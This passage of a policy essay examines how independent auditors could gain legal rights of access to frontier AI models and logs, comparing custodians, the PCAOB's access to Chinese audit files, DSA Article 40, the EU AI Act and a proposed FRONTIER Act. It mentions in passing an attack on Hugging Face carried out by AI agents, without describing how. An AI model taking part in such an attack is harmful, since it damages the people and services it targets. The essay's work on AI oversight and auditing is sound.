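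Some security measures can weaken an audit's independence by showing the developer what is being tested. Hurel and colleagues, for example, propose that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch attempts to copy the model. A neutral custodian could review the queries instead and tell the company only if it found something suspicious. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an intermediary of this kind, though they expect companies to resist giving up control.

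An evaluator who keeps her methods secret also loses some of the developer's help. After an early test by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. This is a fair point, since a developer knows its own model best. The evaluator could get the same help by running her secret tests first and then discussing her methods with the developer, as long as she still had access to the model afterwards.

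### When the custodian becomes the gatekeeper

A custodian that can refuse an auditor access has the power that the company gave up. It might refuse because the company pays its fees, or because it owns shares in the company, as Oracle does in TikTok's American business. It might also be slow, and an escrow agent that takes three months to open a deposit is not much use to someone investigating last week's attack.

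Governments can offer strong security and don't need a company's fees, but they have interests of their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes access to leading models as increasingly a matter of national security, with outside evaluators leaning towards national security work. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body given access to assess its safety. The institute published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week, but it didn't get access to the later Mythos 5.1. If the only test site were on a classified American network, foreign evaluators might never get access, and American evaluators might not be allowed to publish their findings.

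The custodian's contract can prevent some of this. It could require the custodian to answer any qualified auditor within, say, five working days, give a written reason for each refusal, and publish the number of refusals. Paying the custodian a flat fee from a common fund would give it less reason to please one company, and banning it from owning shares in its depositors would rule out an arrangement like Oracle's. Brundage and colleagues suggest the PCAOB, which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies, as a possible model for supervising AI auditors. A body modelled on it could also inspect the custodians' vaults and their records of refusals. Common technical standards would help too, and NIST is working with OpenMined on research meant to inform voluntary standards.

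An auditor's best protection is having another site where she can test the model. A second custodian in another country would provide one, but would also create another copy that could be stolen. Splitting the decryption keys would reduce that risk. If each site stored only an encrypted model, and two of three independent keyholders had to agree before either site could run it, someone who stole the second site's copy would get 2 terabytes of data they couldn't read.

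## Legal rights of access and the penalty for refusing

A custodian can release only the models a company has deposited. AI companies have so far been free to deposit none, and almost as free to refuse evaluators access. A law can end that freedom, but many auditing laws leave much of it in place.

### What turns permission into a right

Suppose a law says that AI companies "must cooperate with independent evaluators". After an incident, an evaluator asks for the logs. The company replies that it is already cooperating with someone else, that she doesn't need the logs, and that it will look into the matter after its next launch. It would be hard to prove that any of these replies broke the law.

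A stronger law would specify who may request access, such as any auditor with a government licence, and what the auditor may see, perhaps the complete logs of every agent involved. It would give the company ten working days to produce this evidence, because without a deadline a company can agree to every request and deliver the evidence too late to be useful. If the company objected, someone outside it would have to rule quickly, since otherwise the company would decide which evidence is necessary.

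The penalty for refusing access, multiplied by the probability that it is imposed, also needs to be larger than the company's gain from hiding the evidence. A company that would lose $1.2 billion if the logs delayed its launch is unlikely to be deterred by a 50% chance of a $100 million fine, which is an expected loss of $50 million.

If a regulator can punish a company only for hiding something harmful, she can't prove her case without the evidence the company is hiding. A penalty for refusing access avoids this problem because she has to prove only the refusal.

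### Chinese audit files and American exchanges

For years China cited state secrets and sovereignty in refusing to let the PCAOB's inspectors read the files of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in the United States. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*, the PCAOB had never been able to fully inspect a firm based in mainland China. The PCAOB counted 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that had signed audit reports for 191 public companies in the 13 months to September 2021. Together, those companies were worth about $1.9 trillion.

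The firms could not give in, because their own government controlled the files. American regulators could not fine that government, but they could threaten its companies' access to American stock markets, which it valued. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the SEC would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor fully for three years in a row. The SEC did not have to show that anything was wrong with the accounts.

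China signed an agreement on access on 26 August 2022, and PCAOB staff tested the agreement in Hong Kong from September to November, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). TMTPost reported that the PCAOB chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. Its inspectors saw complete files, kept the information they needed and interviewed the staff who had done the audits. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had full access.

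Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports the regulator's statement that only the leverage from the 2020 law had made this access possible. The regulator had an interest in praising a law that increased its power, but the timing supports its claim. Years of negotiation had achieved little, and China agreed to give access less than two years after Congress passed the law.

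Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said inspectors had found numerous deficiencies, as they had in first inspections in other countries. The first reports, in May 2023, described serious faults in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits inspectors reviewed and three of the four at PwC. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records $7.9 million in fines that November against three firms based in China and four people. The PCAOB was still using its access in July 2025, when, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025), it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies.

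The law also had a weakness. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* explains that the finding of full access restarted the three-year count. A government could in theory have refused for two years, opened the files for one and then refused again. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022, which leaves less room for this. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET*, the board will also consider a new finding as soon as China obstructs it in any way, without waiting for its yearly review.

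A company could also avoid inspection by giving up its American listing. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before China signed the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. They gave other reasons, but they may have included the companies whose files worried Beijing most. A ban would also have hurt American shareholders, much as suspending food aid hurts the people the aid is meant to feed.

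### Social media data, with and without a right

Researchers who study social media have tried to get data both by permission and by legal right. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, an organisation founded by two American professors. Facebook later supplied a huge dataset about the links its users shared. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the dataset's figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook had left out of the dataset about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify.

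Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Nobody has shown that the omission was deliberate, but it would have undermined research on politics either way, because the missing people were probably less political than the rest. Giglietto found the problem only because he had a second set of figures to compare with the first.

Meta, then called Facebook, tried a more careful arrangement for research on the 2020 American election. Outside academics designed experiments with its staff, took no pay from the company and had the final say over what went into their papers. Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, judged the research rigorous. But in a 2023 article in *Science*, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta still set the limits of the academics' work and knew far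 more than they did about its own systems.

One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed posts in chronological order. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed during the study, which reduced the untrustworthy news in it. If so, the experiment may not have measured the feed as it normally works. Academics who have full control over what they publish can still face this problem if the company can change the system during the study.

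A company can also withdraw permission. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow popular posts, in August 2024.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal claim on data held by the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. Their project must concern risks to society, such as threats to elections or children. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data.

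The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, so the platform can raise a real security problem but can't decide the matter itself. A platform that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

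Detailed rules for these applications, which cover non-public data, took effect on 29 October 2025, so researchers have had little time to publish results that would show how well the system works.

A separate part of Article 40, which took effect earlier, covers data that anyone can see on the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted this data. X's terms barred researchers from collecting it automatically. The decision came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, which is too long for a researcher studying an election to wait.

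National courts may be faster, but they don't always settle disputes in time, so a right to election data needs a deadline that falls before the election. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International immediate access to public data about that month's German election. X contested the order, and Germany voted before the dispute was over.

### A duty to be audited

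The DSA also requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. That is a different obligation from Article 40. A company can satisfy a duty to be audited with a signed report, and the auditor it hired may never ask for the most revealing records. Under a right to see particular evidence, somebody else decides what to ask for. (The DSA strengthens its audits by requiring platforms to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, but the platform still chooses the auditor.)

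New York City's law on automated hiring shows how little a duty to audit can achieve on its own. Since 2023, employers who use certain software to screen candidates must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish one, but an outsider couldn't tell which.

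### AI rules now in force

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a company that provides a general-purpose AI model is obeying the Act. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code, through an API or other technical means. Under Article 93, it can order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

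Each request must give a reason and a deadline. Under Article 101, a company that refuses a request or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. These powers became enforceable in August 2026.

The Commission holds the right of access under Article 92, so an evaluator such as METR or Apollo can use it only if the Commission appoints them. The article also doesn't mention interviews with staff. But unlike an evaluator invited by the company, an appointed one would be backed by a regulator that can fine the company for refusing access.

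The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is weaker. The company picks the evaluator and can go without one if it can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. They must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under the law, which defines an incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours but is also mainly a disclosure law.

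Two California bills from 2025 dealt more with auditors than with access. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. The register may help a company find an honest auditor, but it won't help the auditor get logs that the company wants to withhold.

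The White House Accord's promise of an outside auditor or evaluator is voluntary, so a company that refuses an auditor's request risks embarrassment but not a fine.

| Rule | Who gets access | To what | Maximum fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, other information, the model, source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable |
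| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company picks | "Appropriate" access to the model and information | None of its own | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No outside auditor | The state receives the company's reports | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor | The state receives the company's reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
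| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | An auditor the company hires | Records, staff and systems needed to check its safety plan | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | A licensed verifier the company hires | Records, staff and systems needed to judge whether its precautions are adequate | $1 million per violation per day | Proposed |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | None | Voluntary |

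### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further than the American laws now in force. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on the largest companies.

A developer would count as "large" if it had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Every year, it would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety plan. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make the fee depend on the result.

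A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The requirement would cover models like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

On request, the bill would require the company to give the verifier "timely access" to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, an official summary of an earlier draft, described only "sufficient access to company materials". Naming personnel and systems would make it harder for a company to claim that sending documents is enough.

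The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any important limit on its access. The company therefore could not tone the report down before officials saw it. The yearly auditor would have less protection, because the company would receive the report first and publish a redacted version within 30 days. The bill seems inconsistent about what the government would receive, since one clause requires the company to send officials the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

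The bill is weaker on deadlines and on how disputes are settled. "Timely" could mean two days or two months, and there is no quick procedure for deciding whether a particular log is reasonably necessary. The verifier could refer the matter to the US attorney general or to participating state attorneys general, who could sue for a fine and a court order. Disputes about redactions would move faster, because a Commerce Department official would have to rule within 30 days. But only government officials could ask for that ruling, so a verifier who thought the company had redacted too much would have to persuade one of them to request it.

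A fine of $1 million a day may also be too small. Suppose a company's new model would earn $20 million a day, and handing over the requested logs would delay its launch by 60 days. The delay would cost $1.2 billion. Refusing for a whole year would cost at most $365 million in fines if the refusal counted as one violation, though a court might count each missing log separately. Under the EU's 3% limit, a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion. That would deter it only if it thought the chance of receiving the full fine was above 80%. A court order to produce the logs might work better than either fine, since a company that defied it would be in contempt of court.

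The verifiers would have their own reason to insist on access. If a verified model turned out to lack adequate precautions, the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it. A verifier that accepted a narrow set of logs and missed a serious fault could lose its business.

If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due in about July. The largest companies would then have a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier, so some might not have one until the second half of 2028.

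The bill went to committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and has not advanced since. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would reportedly add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

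Its effect on state laws is the main point of dispute. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The ban was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could not require better audits if the federal ones proved weak. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not yet released the full text.

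Industry would prefer one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state requirements burden small companies most. This concern is fair for AI law in general but weak for frontier audits, since the bill's audit duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Some large developers accept the principle of compulsory outside reviews. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed them.

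### Trade secrets and security

Companies most often object that wider access would expose trade secrets. The DSA and the FRONTIER Act both address this mainly by restricting how the evidence can be used and shared, so a company can't withhold it just by calling it a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act would let the verifier read the unredacted record. The company could redact the public report if it described each redaction and gave a reason for it.

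These restrictions can still make a right of access nearly useless. Under the bill, a company could stop its yearly auditor from taking notes or copying anything. An auditor who had to compare a thousand long transcripts from memory would miss a great deal. But any restrictions on verifiers must be "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. It would make sense to extend that test to the yearly auditor and let both keep notes in a locked room on the company's premises.

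Security is a harder problem, because a legal right of access would bring in more auditors, and some would be careless. But a right to examine a model need not include a right to take it away, and a judge could order the test to take place in an enclave or at a neutral site. The government would also need to protect its own files, because an office holding unredacted reports on every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

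The FRONTIER Act would exempt the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. This helps security, but the public would have to rely on the company's redacted version and on officials' willingness to challenge it.

### Box-ticking and capture

A compulsory audit can also become a formality. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own plan, so a company could pass by writing an undemanding plan and following it. The government would set minimum requirements for the plans, which should help if the requirements are specific.

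The verifier's broader assessment avoids this problem but has a vaguer standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and the company would choose between them. Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would remove that choice. The bill would at least let the government order an extra assessment as a check on an earlier one, which could work if officials used this power often and chose the second verifier themselves.

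Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a law, and that the government could remove verifiers whose work failed (Fathom, 2026). This is plausible for testing methods, but competition for clients is more dangerous because a company may prefer the verifier that asks for the fewest logs.

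The regulator may also become too close to the industry. Under the bill, one official, appointed by the secretary of commerce, would license the verifiers and rule on redactions. An administration that wanted American AI companies to win a race with China might choose someone who rarely ruled against them. State attorneys general could bring their own cases, a useful safeguard, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold. The bill would also have the GAO report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum GreaterWrong, takes this as a sign that Congress has learned from finance. But the report could only warn Congress, which would then have to act.

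The bill's strongest power is hard to use against a company that withholds evidence. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The logs that would show such a risk may be the ones the company has refused to hand over. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, to make companies close known gaps in their precautions, and that power could also cover gaps in access.

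Congress could penalize AI developers that withhold evidence by copying the approach it took with Chinese audit files. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration. Congress could make registration depend on a statement from the verifier that it had received the evidence it asked for, with a quick appeal for companies that thought a request unreasonable. A company that withheld its logs would then risk its right to operate, and the government would not have to guess what was in them. The bill's fine for operating without registration, only $10,000 a day, would need to be larger.
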